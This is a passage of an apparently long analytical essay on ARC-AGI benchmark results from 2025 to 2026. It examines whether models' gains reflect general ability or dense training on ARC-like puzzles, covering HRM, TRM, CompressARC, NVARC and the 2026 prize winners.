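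Digits also offer shortcuts that colours don't. In one ConceptARC task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the values that appeared least often, sorted them by size and returned the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. Beger and colleagues asked models to state their rules on all 480 ConceptARC test items. For about 27% of o3's correct grids, the rule was wrong or relied on a pattern the designers had not intended. The figure for people was about 7%, although the researchers could not classify another 19% of the human rules. A model can find such shortcuts while solving a task, so they don't prove that it has trained on ARC. They may explain some of the loss when the digits are removed.

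Presenting the items as images reduced the scores far more than using symbols did. Without tools, o3 solved 77.1% of the ConceptARC items as text and 5.6% as images. Much of the drop came from a problem with vision. When o3 could run Python code on the images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the items but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%.

GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks when they were written in symbols instead of digits, so most of its performance did not depend on the digits. Some of that 65% may come from ARC training. A model that has practised on thousands of puzzles about falling objects could recognize falling in any notation. And since the tasks were public, GPT-5.2 might have seen some of the solutions.

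### Near-perfect scores by November 2026

Since o3's release, scores on both versions have risen almost to the maximum. The table gives results on the semi-private tasks. The figures for early 2026 come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, and the last two rows come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
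| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 31.1% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 77% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ARC Prize's results page score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the test can no longer rank the best models. Much smaller models also do well. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, scored 87.5%, the same as o3-preview with 1,024 samples per task.

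On ARC-AGI-2, the best models score far above the average person. A LessWrong post, *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, puts the average human score at about 53%. The post notes that the test-takers had 90 minutes and an incentive to skip hard puzzles, so they would probably have scored higher if they had tried their best on every task. The post also predicted that no system would ever exceed 95%.

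### Coverage or broader ability

Models may have improved on ARC because their training covered ARC-like puzzles more densely, or because they got better at solving unfamiliar problems in general. Both probably happened. People disagree about how much each contributed, and most of the available evidence fits either explanation.

Reasoning models improved in other fields over the same period. Chollet and colleagues mention a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at that year's world finals in university programming. They see the same two conditions behind these results and the progress on ARC's grid puzzles: plenty of relevant training material and answers that a computer can check. Gains in all three fields suggest a general improvement, but a company could also have produced them by running a separate practice loop in each field.

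Users' experience is also mixed. Some users whose reactions Mowshowitz collected found Gemini 3.1 Pro brilliant at single hard questions but unreliable at longer practical work, and one commenter called the Gemini models a perfect example of benchmarks that don't reflect real use. These are anecdotes, and the model also led several broad comparisons unrelated to ARC.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, which has a new format, at first seemed to favour the coverage explanation. In the spring of 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro had already scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the new benchmark's games, which assume the same Core Knowledge as ARC-AGI-2. If the models had become good at unfamiliar problems in general, one would expect higher scores. The comparison is imperfect because the games also require exploration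 and memory, and the scoring severely penalises wasted moves. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on the games.

The training experiment that was missing for o3 would be much more informative. A company could train two copies of a model, one without any data resembling ARC puzzles, and compare them on the hidden tasks. If the copy without ARC material scored 90% on ARC-AGI-2, coverage would explain very little of the result, whereas a score of 30% would mean it explained most of it. The company would have to remove generated puzzles as well as the public ones, since the loop can produce millions of new puzzles that a search for known tasks would miss.

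Outsiders would have to vary the test instead. They could write puzzles that use the same basic ideas in a different format, such as hexagonal grids, solid blocks or networks of connected dots. They would also have to test these puzzles on people and keep the ones found to be about as hard as ARC-AGI-2. A model with broad ability should then score about as well as before, while one that depends on dense practice with square grids should score much lower, with a larger drop the further the puzzles get from that format. The organizers now recommend something similar for all future tests, with hidden tasks that differ in kind from anything publicly available to developers.

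## Small networks trained only on ARC: HRM, TRM and CompressARC

Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can list the ARC puzzles that their models trained on. Some much smaller networks start with random weights and train only on ARC tasks, so their training data is open to inspection and includes no Python or web pages about the benchmark. Three such networks attracted attention in 2025. They scored between 20% and 45% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, and the best outscored several large language models of the time.

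These networks clearly did not pick up ARC material from the internet, but their designers still knew a good deal about ARC. Wind made "flip left-right" an operation in his language. The designers of the small networks knew that a mirrored ARC task is still a sensible ARC task, and they built this into the training data or the layers. Researchers have since removed or replaced parts of these systems, which gives some idea of how much each design choice contributed.

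### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that HRM solved 40.3% of the public evaluation tasks with 27 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, had scored 34.5%.

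Wang and colleagues credited HRM's performance to its brain-inspired design. It has a fast module for details and a slow module for planning. The fast module updates several times, then the slow one updates once, and the cycle repeats. When they trained a transformer (the standard network design behind language models) the same way, it scored only 21%.

That comparison changed more than the two modules. HRM also has an outer loop that lets it run again from where it left off to improve its draft answer. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested the modules and the loop separately. When the researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size but kept the loop, the score came within about five points of HRM's. They hadn't tuned the transformer, and HRM used more compute, so the hierarchy may not account for all of that gap.

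The refinement loop mattered much more. Allowing one refinement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from using the loop in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both got a single pass at test time. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two other sets of experiments in which the two-module structure was also not the main reason for HRM's performance.

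HRM's hierarchical design, which made it famous, contributed little, while its refinement loop contributed a lot but got less attention. The loop hardly counts as knowledge about ARC, though, since Wang and colleagues used the same method for Sudoku and mazes.

ARC Prize also ran HRM on the semi-private tasks, where it scored 32%, down from 41% on the public ones. The organizers called the drop "on the high side of normal variation" and said an overfitted model might have fallen to 10% or less. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about five points between sets of 100 and 400 tasks. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

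### Labels in place of examples

A person looks at all the examples of an ARC task together and compares them. HRM never does this. Its designers split each task into single pairs and gave the pairs a shared label, which is a list of numbers that the network adjusts during training. For the falling-cell task, the training would look roughly like this:

```
training   label 17 + input of pair 1   ->   output of pair 1
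           label 17 + input of pair 2   ->   output of pair 2
test       label 17 + test input        ->   ?
```

Label 17 starts as random numbers. Training adjusts these numbers and the network's weights until the network produces the right output when given the label and either input. By then the label and the weights together must contain something like the rule "cells fall", which the network applies to the test input.

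HRM therefore can't solve a task it wasn't trained on. A new task's label contains only random numbers, and the network receives no examples as input, so it has no information about the rule. So HRM has to train on the example pairs of the tasks it will be tested on. ARC Prize's semi-private run combined training and testing and took more than nine hours for 100 tasks.

Some people called this training on the test. That is wrong if they meant that HRM saw the answers, because the outputs for the test inputs stayed hidden. Adjusting a network on a test task's examples is called test-time training, and it is comparable to a person studying the examples. HRM's designers told ARC Prize that they had also tried giving the network a task's other examples directly as input. This worked well on larger ARC-like collections, but the labels worked much better on ARC itself, which has few tasks.

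HRM also trained on 560 tasks outside the test: the 400 public training tasks and the 160 ConceptARC tasks. When ARC Prize left these out, the score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance comes from training on the test tasks, and that learning from other tasks has limited benefit.

I think this underestimates how much the other tasks help, because each evaluation task still shared a network with 399 others. ARC Prize had no time to train a separate network for every task, but guessed that HRM would score about 21% if trained that way. A researcher who publishes as mvakde later ran this experiment on a different small network, and reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the score dropped from 44% to 20%. If HRM behaves similarly, about half of its score depends on learning from other ARC tasks.

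Chollet and colleagues call these systems "zero-pretraining" methods, which is accurate in that no training happens before the run that includes the test tasks. But during that run, HRM learns from hundreds of other puzzles what ARC rules tend to be like, much as Wind did by hand.

### Rotated and recoloured copies

A few examples per task are far too few to train a network, so the designers make altered copies, a technique called augmentation. They rotate, flip, shift and recolour a task's grids, always changing the input and output of a pair in the same way. This is the first pair of the falling-cell task with two such copies (b is blue, r is red):

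```
                 input      output
original         b . .      . . .
                 . . .      . . .
                 . . .      b . .

recoloured       r . .      . . .
                 . . .      . . .
                 . . .      r . .

quarter-turn     . . b      b . .
clockwise        . . .      . . .
                 . . .      . . .
```

If the rule of a task is that a cell falls to the floor, recolouring the task leaves the rule the same, but rotating it can make the cell slide to the left wall instead. HRM therefore gives each altered version its own label.

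HRM used up to 1,000 altered copies of each task. ARC Prize found that 300 worked almost as well, and that even 30 came within 4% of the best result. The copies also help at test time, when HRM solves each altered version of the test input, reverses the alteration, and submits the two most common answers.

A computer can make the copies automatically, so they contain no information about a task beyond the original pairs and the list of permitted changes. The designers supplied that short list, and to do so they had to know that ARC tasks remain valid after such changes. The same list would be wrong for many other kinds of picture. For example, a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and swapping the colours of a traffic light changes what drivers should do.

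Most people would also work this out quickly, and a few kinds of alteration build in little knowledge compared with Wind's 142 variants. It is harder to tell whether the layers and labels add much more.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal presented the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler relative of HRM with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that TRM scored 44.6% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on that of ARC-AGI-2. The paper won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

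TRM works with three things: the labelled input grid x, its current answer y, and a working memory z. In outline, training runs as follows:

```
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            update z, using x, y and z
        update y, using y and z
    compare y with the correct grid and adjust the weights
```

The same two layers do all the updating. Each of the 16 rounds applies them 21 times, so a round runs as many layers in sequence as a 42-layer network. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers made the results worse on Sudoku, probably because a bigger network overfits on so little data.

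Most of the paper's experiments on individual parts used Sudoku, but one compared two designs on both Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1. The first used self-attention, the standard transformer method, which lets each cell draw on information from any other cell depending on what the cells contain. The second used a simpler layer that combines cells in a fixed pattern. The simpler layer scored higher on Sudoku (87.4% compared with 74.7%) but lower on ARC-AGI-1 (29.6% compared with 44.6%). Jolicoeur-Martineau acknowledges that different problems may need different designs, but this is still a case of choosing a design by its ARC score.

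*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) later examined the trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had published, counting only the top answer for each of the 400 public evaluation tasks.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Vote over 1,000 altered copies | 40.00% |
| Original test input only, no vote | 29.25% |
| With the vote, but a blank label | 0% |
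| With the vote, but a random wrong label | 0% |

The zeros are to be expected, because TRM, like HRM, isn't given the examples when it answers. Without the correct label, it cannot determine which rule to apply. A person who saw only the test input would also do very badly. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the label retrieves a stored program, which the network then carries out. Their result fits this idea, though they didn't look inside the network to confirm it.

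They also found that TRM had 38.25% of answers right after the first step of the loop and 40.50% after the fourth. This agrees with ARC Prize's finding that HRM's loop helps mainly during training. At test time, TRM behaves as if it nearly always has its answer after the first step, rather than reasoning its way there gradually.

The labels also make the claim of 7 million parameters misleading, because every altered copy of a task has its own label. With 960 tasks, 1,000 copies of each and 512 numbers per label, they contain about 490 million adjustable numbers. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, mvakde conservatively estimates the total parameter count at more than 300 million and argues that such a table of labels encourages memorization. In TRM's defence, the network uses only one label at a time, and the test answers are not among the grids it could have memorized.

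McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, estimates that fully training TRM takes about 750,000 steps, while the 2025 competition's time limit allowed about 15,000 smaller ones. McGovern therefore trained the network on public ARC tasks beforehand and only adapted it during the contest. *How to Train Your HRM* studies a similar approach for HRM, in which the last stage trains a specialized copy for each task. A network prepared this way is pretrained, though only on ARC.

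### CompressARC and the shortest description

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University, trains a new network from random weights for each puzzle and uses it to answer only that puzzle. Each network has only 76,000 parameters. Liao and Gu (2025) report in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* that CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes for each.

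The method assumes that the shortest description of some data usually captures the rule behind it. Suppose someone must write the shortest program that prints the whole falling-cell task, including the missing answer, which they may fill in however they like. With enough grids, a program that lists only the inputs and applies the rule "cells fall" is shorter than one that lists every grid cell by cell. The correct answer then takes the least extra code to print, because the program already contains the rule that produces it.

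Searching through all programs would take far too long, so CompressARC uses a network as its program. The network turns a set of random numbers, z, into a complete set of grids. Training adjusts the network's weights and the distribution from which z comes, so as to minimize

L = KL(z) + cross-entropy(known grids)

The first term counts the bits needed to specify how z differs from pure noise. The second counts the bits needed to correct the network's mistakes on the grids in the puzzle. The formula leaves out the missing answer, so the network can fill it in freely. After 2,000 steps, the program submits the two answers that came up most often, giving less weight to early and uncertain ones.

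L leaves out the weights, an omission that Liao and Gu call "somewhat reckless". At 32 bits each, 76,000 weights take 2.4 million bits, while a plain list of the cells in a ten-by-ten grid takes 332. CompressARC therefore doesn't literally find anything close to the shortest description. The design of the layers helps keep the weights from simply storing the puzzle.

### What Liao and Gu built into the layers

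Liao and Gu write that they heavily engineered the network so it would tend to produce grids that look like ARC puzzles. They didn't train it on the public training tasks, but they used those tasks to improve the design. The table lists the main parts.

| Built-in part | Effect |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | Reordering the examples, swapping colours, or rotating or flipping the grids changes the network's output in the same way and in no other |
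| Separate storage for combinations such as colour and column, or colour and direction | The network can record a fact such as "this column is red" without describing every cell |
| Averaging and copying | Information moves between cells, rows, columns, colours and examples |
| Softmax | Turns a vague preference among several options into a clear choice |
| Cumulative maximum in eight directions | Carries a mark from one cell to all the cells beyond it |
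| Shift in eight directions | Moves a pattern by one cell |
| Exchange between directions | Relates directions to each other by the angle between them |

Because of the symmetry, the network can't favour blue over red unless z encodes that preference, which takes extra bits. HRM has to learn that colours are interchangeable from a thousand altered copies, whereas CompressARC has this property before any training. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) also makes symbols interchangeable by design, in a network related to TRM that has 2 million parameters instead of 7 million.

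The cumulative maximum comes closest to one of Wind's operations. Applied to the right along a row with a single marked cell, it fills the rest of the row:

```
before     . . b . . .
after      . . b b b b
```

The network still has to learn whether a puzzle needs such a line, and in which direction and colour, but not how to draw one.

Liao and Gu built some knowledge of ARC into the software outside the network. If every example output is the same size as its input, the software makes the answer the same size as its input too. Otherwise, if all the example outputs are the same size, it uses that size. It also excludes any colour that doesn't appear in the puzzle, because Liao and Gu noticed that ARC answers almost never introduce a new colour. They also treat black as a background colour.

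One puzzle shows what the designers contributed and what the network learned. Light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the solver has to colour the side boxes red at the top, blue at the bottom, green on the right and yellow on the left. After 50 steps the network copied the dividing lines. After 350 it put the right colours in the right boxes, though untidily, and by 1,500 it had settled on the answer. When Liao and Gu examined z, they found a table that matched the four colours with the four directions. They had designed a place for such a table, but the network learned the entries from about three examples.

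CompressARC's successes and failures also follow its design. It can crop, fill in gaps, connect dots with lines and move objects short distances, and Liao and Gu believe that particular layers provide each of these abilities. It can't count, rotate or enlarge a shape, tell whether a shape is connected, or simulate an agent that pursues a goal. Its symmetry makes it handle a rotated puzzle like the original, but this doesn't help with a puzzle whose rule is to rotate something. Liao and Gu tried adding a layer for copying shapes, which they considered more specific to ARC and less relevant to general intelligence. The layer worked on toy puzzles but not well enough on real ones.

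The best way to measure how much these layers help would be to remove them one at a time. The closest available evidence is a comparison with a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, which Liao and Gu also trained from scratch on each puzzle. It solved three of the 400 evaluation tasks, or 0.75%. This suggests that ordinary image layers are of little use here, but the special layers don't explain the whole 19-point gap, because the U-Net also lacked the compression method and automatically failed every puzzle whose output differs in size from its input.

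Wind's program solved 117 of the same 400 tasks, and CompressARC solved 80. Both rely on their designers' understanding of ARC grids. But Wind's search could only choose from ready-made operations, while CompressARC learns how to combine much simpler ones from the puzzle it is solving. CompressARC's result therefore seems to me stronger evidence of the solver's own ability, despite the lower score.

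### Plain transformers in 2026

mvakde set out to reach similar scores without special architecture. The first version was a transformer with four layers and 28 million parameters, with no loop and no built-in symmetries, and it scored 27.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. A version with eight layers reached 44% in 2026, after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card that cost 67 cents to rent. This matches TRM, so neither recursion nor a brain-like hierarchy is necessary for such a score.

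mvakde dropped those features but kept three others: augmentation, a label for each task, and a special way of numbering the cells. Language models usually number their input in a single line, so the network has to find out which cells lie above one another. mvakde instead gave each cell a row, a column and a layer, as if the output grid lay on top of the input grid. Retraining without these features gave the following results.

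| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 44% |
| Cells numbered in a single line | 24% |
| No task labels | 24% |
| Each task trained separately | 20% |

The numbering of the cells therefore accounts for 20 points, almost half the score. It takes very little code and contains no puzzle rules, but it encodes the fact that the data are pairs of flat grids whose cells correspond. The score without labels is surprising next to TRM's zero. The two probably differ because mvakde retrained the network, which could then learn to recognize some tasks from how their inputs look, whereas TRM had learned to depend on its labels.

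The last row is close to CompressARC's 20%, so an ordinary transformer with altered copies and well-chosen coordinates does about as well on single puzzles as a network with hand-made layers. Wang and colleagues had also found that a plain transformer matched CompressARC, though theirs had many tasks to learn from. Designers can apparently supply much of the same knowledge through either the data or the architecture.

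*ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, by N8Programs, describes another small transformer, which relies less on its design. It has 50 million parameters and uses the standard format of the Qwen3 language models. It solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks with a single answer before test-time training, and 47.75% afterwards with two attempts and 128 altered copies of each test input. By then it had processed 3 billion tokens. The public ARC tasks contain a few million tokens at most, so nearly all of the 3 billion must have been repetition, altered copies or generated puzzles.

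None of these networks has done well on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC scored 4%, mvakde's network 7% and TRM 7.8%. The last two scores are on public tasks, and Chollet and colleagues don't specify which set CompressARC was tested on. Knowing that puzzles can be turned and recoloured seems to help much less when each puzzle combines several rules.

mvakde regards built-in knowledge and altered copies as a form of cheating, including in mvakde's own system, and wants to get rid of the copies next. mvakde also points to a line in ARC Prize's testing policy which requires that the test-taker must not know what the test will be. Some critics read it as a ban on test-time training. In mvakde's reading it applies to the human designer, and is meant to discourage people from shaping a system around the evaluation tasks. It is hard to say on which side of that line the cell coordinates fall. They would suit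 any problem with two matching grids, but mvakde chose them for ARC.

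## Systems built for the prize: NVARC in 2025 and the winners of 2026

Small networks like HRM and TRM are easy to inspect, but they score under 10% on ARC-AGI-2. The best commercial models score over 90%, but their makers do not publish the training data. Entries to ARC Prize's yearly Kaggle contest come closest to combining a good score with an open design.

Each entry runs offline on one computer with four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards and has twelve hours for 240 hidden tasks, or three minutes per task. Because ARC Prize requires teams to publish their code, anyone can search it for operations like Wind's or rerun it with parts removed.

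Many entries start from an open-weight language model, which anyone can download. The rules require an open licence for such third-party parts, but they don't require the model's developer to disclose its training data. A team could therefore unknowingly enter a model that had been trained on thousands of ARC puzzles.

### How NVARC made its puzzles

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA built NVARC, which won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. They started from Qwen3 4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. NVARC's published code has three parts: a pipeline that generates puzzles, an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 solver, and an improved version of TRM.

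The team built the pipeline to cope with the time limit, because a model that writes out long chains of reasoning would have been too slow on the contest computer. NVIDIA describes the solution as moving "all complex reasoning offline into a synthetic data pipeline". The team broke puzzles down into concepts and used increasingly strong open models to build new puzzles in stages. The small model then only had to recognize patterns and adapt them.

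This produced about 103,000 puzzles, roughly a hundred times as many as the organizers supply for training. Altered copies brought the training data to 3.2 million puzzles. The team published the puzzles and the text it had built them from.

NVIDIA comes close to conceding the critics' point, since it says most of the reasoning happens before the test. Still, the small model failed about three quarters of the private tasks, so the 103,000 puzzles didn't cover everything those tasks required, at least for a model of that size.

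Generated puzzles vary in how much they differ from the public ones. Hodel's Re-ARC, which NVARC also used, is a set of programs that make new examples of the rules in the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. In a task where cells fall, for example, it could change where the cells start, but they would always fall. In another project, BARC, a language model wrote new generator programs based on existing ones, and these programs can also produce puzzles with new rules.

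People now need to do much less of this work. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* describes how the makers of CHARM (2026), a network for ARC, extended Re-ARC to the 609 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks it did not cover. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the generators, using the tasks, a guide to Re-ARC's language and a set of instructions. People had to correct only 19 of the 609 generators. The review also revealed nine errors in ARC's example grids.

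### Training on each hidden task

NVARC's solver follows the ARChitects' design, in which a language model reads grids as text and writes its answer as text. Before answering, the solver uses test-time training. One common way to do this is to hide the output of one example, have the model predict it from the others, and adjust the model when it gets cells wrong.

Adjusting all 4 billion parameters for every task would be slow. NVARC instead uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each table of weights W as it is and adds a correction:

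W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. NVARC gave B 256 columns and A 256 rows. If W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it contains 6.6 million numbers, while B and A together contain 1.3 million. The solver learns a separate correction for each task.

The ARChitects' method then searches for several candidate answers. For each cell, the model assigns a probability to every colour, and the solver follows all sequences of choices whose combined probability stays above a limit. It then rotates and reflects the task and checks the probability the model assigns to each candidate in every version. A correct answer should be probable in all versions, while a mistake that depends on the order in which the model reads the cells may be probable in only one. The designers supplied this check, which relies on the same symmetries as HRM's altered copies.

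NVIDIA calls test-time training essential for leading ARC systems but does not report NVARC's score without it. N8Programs' much smaller transformer solved few tasks before it had test-time training, so a large share of NVARC's score probably depends on that training too.

### Separating the data from the method

The ARChitects kept improving their own solver during the 2025 contest and report that it reached 16.94% on the leaderboard in August, before they switched to a different kind of model. NVARC used the same basic method with its own puzzles and reached 27.64%. The gap of about 11 points is a rough measure of what the puzzles contributed, but NVARC had also improved the solver and had up to twelve weeks longer to work on it.

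*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) tested the effect of training data more directly. Nguyen and Trinh took a version of NVARC's model that the NVARC team released later, trained it further on different sets of puzzles, and evaluated the resulting models on the 120 semi-private tasks.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.96% |
| 1,920 records of real ARC tasks | 31.72% |
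| The same, with all four graphics cards and better scheduling | 33.06% |
| The real tasks plus 95,993 generated ones | 28.61% |

Training on the real tasks added almost three points, about as much as Case and Danger gained over this model by combining NVARC with AlexNot. The generated tasks added nothing, and no version trained on them did better than the one trained on real tasks alone. Repeated runs of the same setup typically differ by about two points, so small differences in the table could be luck.

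Nguyen and Trinh had taken great care over their puzzles. They wrote a language in which a program selects an object, transforms it and draws the result. This made-up puzzle uses a rule of that kind (b is blue, r is red):

```
input        largest object   holes filled   drawn alone
b b b . r    b b b . .        b b b . .      b b b
b . b . .    b . b . .        b b b . .      b b b
b b b . r    b b b . .        b b b . .      b b b
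```

The first version of the language had 50 ways to select an object, 48 ways to transform it, 27 ways to draw it, and two definitions of when cells are connected. That gives

50 × 48 × 27 × 2 = 129,600

possible rules. Picking one of them takes 17 bits, slightly less than Wind's program needed to pick a chain of three operations. His language and theirs are much alike, but Wind's program searched his language while solving a task, and Nguyen and Trinh used theirs only to produce training data.

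A later version added more kinds of rule, and the two versions together supplied 12,000 rules for the training puzzles. Software rejected any rule that behaved like one already in the collection, even if its code looked different. It also checked that each puzzle's examples distinguished its rule from the most similar ones, and that none of 12 simple tricks, such as cropping the picture or copying an earlier answer, would solve the puzzle.

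Despite these checks, the puzzles didn't look much like ARC tasks. They always had six colours, and their typical input grid was twice as large as that of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. The output was the same size as the input in about 10% of the pairs, compared with 70% in the real tasks. A model trained on such puzzles may learn patterns that don't hold in real tasks. There were also a hundred generated examples for every real one, so the real tasks may have had little influence on the final model.

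The result partly supports the critics. If the model had mainly needed practice in finding rules, the 12,000 new ones should have helped. They didn't, but 1,920 records of real tasks did, which suggests that the model gained from learning what ARC's authors tend to do. However, it had already practised on NVARC's 103,000 puzzles, so more practice of the same kind might have added nothing. Training Qwen3 4B without those puzzles and then using the same test-time procedure would show what they contributed.

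### General reasoning models on the contest computer

Much of the progress in 2026 came from starting with a better model. Nguyen and Trinh also tried Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model from Alibaba that ARC Prize had measured at about 42% on the semi-private tasks with no time limit. It initially scored 26.81% within the contest's limits, and Nguyen and Trinh raised that to 44.03%.

Nguyen and Trinh trained the model on 1,036 of its own solutions to ARC tasks, keeping only those with the correct answer. But most of the gain came from better use of the twelve hours. The computer could produce about 21 million tokens in that time, or 62,000 for each of roughly 340 test grids. They limited how long the model could work on any one grid and had it make a long first attempt at every grid before starting a second attempt at any. They also had it write a Python program after each answer and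 checked the program on the examples.

The program check relies on ARC's solved examples, but dividing up the time takes no knowledge of the puzzles. The final score was within two points of what the unmodified model could do without a time limit, so Nguyen and Trinh mostly recovered an ability the model already had. It is not known whether that ability came from ARC-like puzzles in Alibaba's training data, and the same uncertainty applies to the commercial models.

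Their best result, 56.67%, came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each of its layers contains 512 small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. All the experts still take up memory, so Nguyen and Trinh deleted 216 per layer. To choose which ones, they ranked the experts by how much they contributed to programming tasks, then refined the selection using records of which experts the model relied on when it solved public ARC tasks. This freed memory for the computer to work on more text at once.

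This is an unusual way to fit a system to a test, because the designers used the public tasks to decide what to remove. Removing those parts could make the model worse at other things without lowering its ARC score. The designers also ran 189 tests on the same 120 semi-private tasks while developing the three systems, so their chosen setup may be somewhat fitted to those tasks, and the private score could be lower.

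### The winners of 2026

The organizers released the 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Four teams passed 85%, the target set by ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, and shared a $150,000 bonus. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and first in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, where it scored 72.56% and Fields Model came second.

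EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Chen's 91.25% is close to the 95.8% that ARC Prize lists for GPT-6.2 on the semi-private tasks, although Chen's system had to run offline on four graphics cards.

Luck can explain very little of the rise from 24% to 91%. The standard error of Chen's score is 2.6 points. The two contests drew 98,208 entries, but even if picking the best of them had added ten points to Chen's score, Chen's system would still have solved more than three times as many tasks as NVARC.

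Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but doesn't say how much each contributed. For comparison with the winning score, a 2026 network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the leaderboard. That is eight points more than NVARC had scored there with a model about 50 times as large. A network trained from scratch has no general knowledge from language, so preparation for ARC alone is apparently enough to solve more than a third of the hidden tasks.

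Nguyen and Trinh scored 56.67% with a strong general model and a moderate amount of work on ARC. Chen's system scored almost 35 points more. The difference could have come from a better base model, more ARC-like training data, better software around the model, or a combination of these.

### What a high private score rules out

A high private score almost completely rules out memorized answers, because neither contestants nor the developers of open models could have trained on the private tasks. It also rules out most tuning to the private scores, because ARC Prize showed teams only their semi-private scores during the contest, as it did in 2025. Even if the organizers used the same private tasks in both years, hardly any information about them could have reached the 2026 entrants.

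The score can't rule out knowledge-dependent overfitting, since dense practice on similar puzzles would also help with the private tasks. Because NVARC published its generated puzzles, ARC Prize could find the ones most similar to each private task and check whether NVARC mainly solved the tasks that had a close match in its training data. If it solved 60% of the tasks with a close match and 5% of the rest, dense practice would be the likely explanation, especially if the two groups were equally hard for people. If it solved 24% of both groups, it would have learned something more general from the generated puzzles. Only the organizers could make this comparison, because nobody else can see the private tasks, and they would need to take some care in judging whether two puzzles are similar.

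### From static puzzles to games

Success on a different kind of test also helps distinguish broad ability from preparation for a particular test. Tufa Labs and Fields Model took the first two places in both contests, which is encouraging. A program that could only complete static grids couldn't play an ARC-AGI-3 game at all, because it would never choose an action or learn what the keys do.

But a team can enter a different program in each contest. If Chen wrote one system for the puzzles and another for the games, the double success would mainly show that Chen is good at building such systems. That would fit the critics' view that much of an ARC score is due to the designer. Running the same system in both contests, changing only how it receives grids and returns answers or actions, would give better evidence of the solver's intelligence.

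Tufa Labs had described an earlier ARC-AGI-3 entry, the Duck, when it won a prize halfway through the 2026 contest. ARC Prize's account of that round's three winners shows how much the designers' contributions varied.

| Entry | Model | What the designers supplied | What the system did during a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Duck (first) | Qwen 3.6 27B | The game state as Python variables, images of the board, a tool for enlarging parts of it, and a rule that drops old messages | Wrote and ran its own code, and chose which view of the board to use |
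| Reki (second) | Gemma-4-31B | Labelled images, a fixed answer format, and rules about where to click | Planned one to four actions at a time and updated its notes about every ten steps |
| forge (third) | Gemma-4-31B | Much the same format as Reki, plus optional software for comparing possible actions | Kept notes and chose actions |

Reki's click rules are the clearest case of built-in knowledge about the games. When the system clicked to explore, or had no better option, the rules directed it to small shapes in rare colours that looked like buttons. If clicking one type of object never changed anything, the system stopped clicking that type for the rest of the level. A person would also try the buttons first, but Reki did so because its designer had written that preference into the rules.

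Adding more hand-made parts did not necessarily raise scores. Tufa Labs reported that its model played worse with tools written for it than when it improvised, and credited its gains to better base models and to giving the model images as well as text. forge got its best score with the optional software switched off. Its author also found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly. These are the contestants' own observations from a few runs, but they fit the organizers' aim of making the public games less useful to study.

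### The organizers' conclusions and ARC-AGI-4

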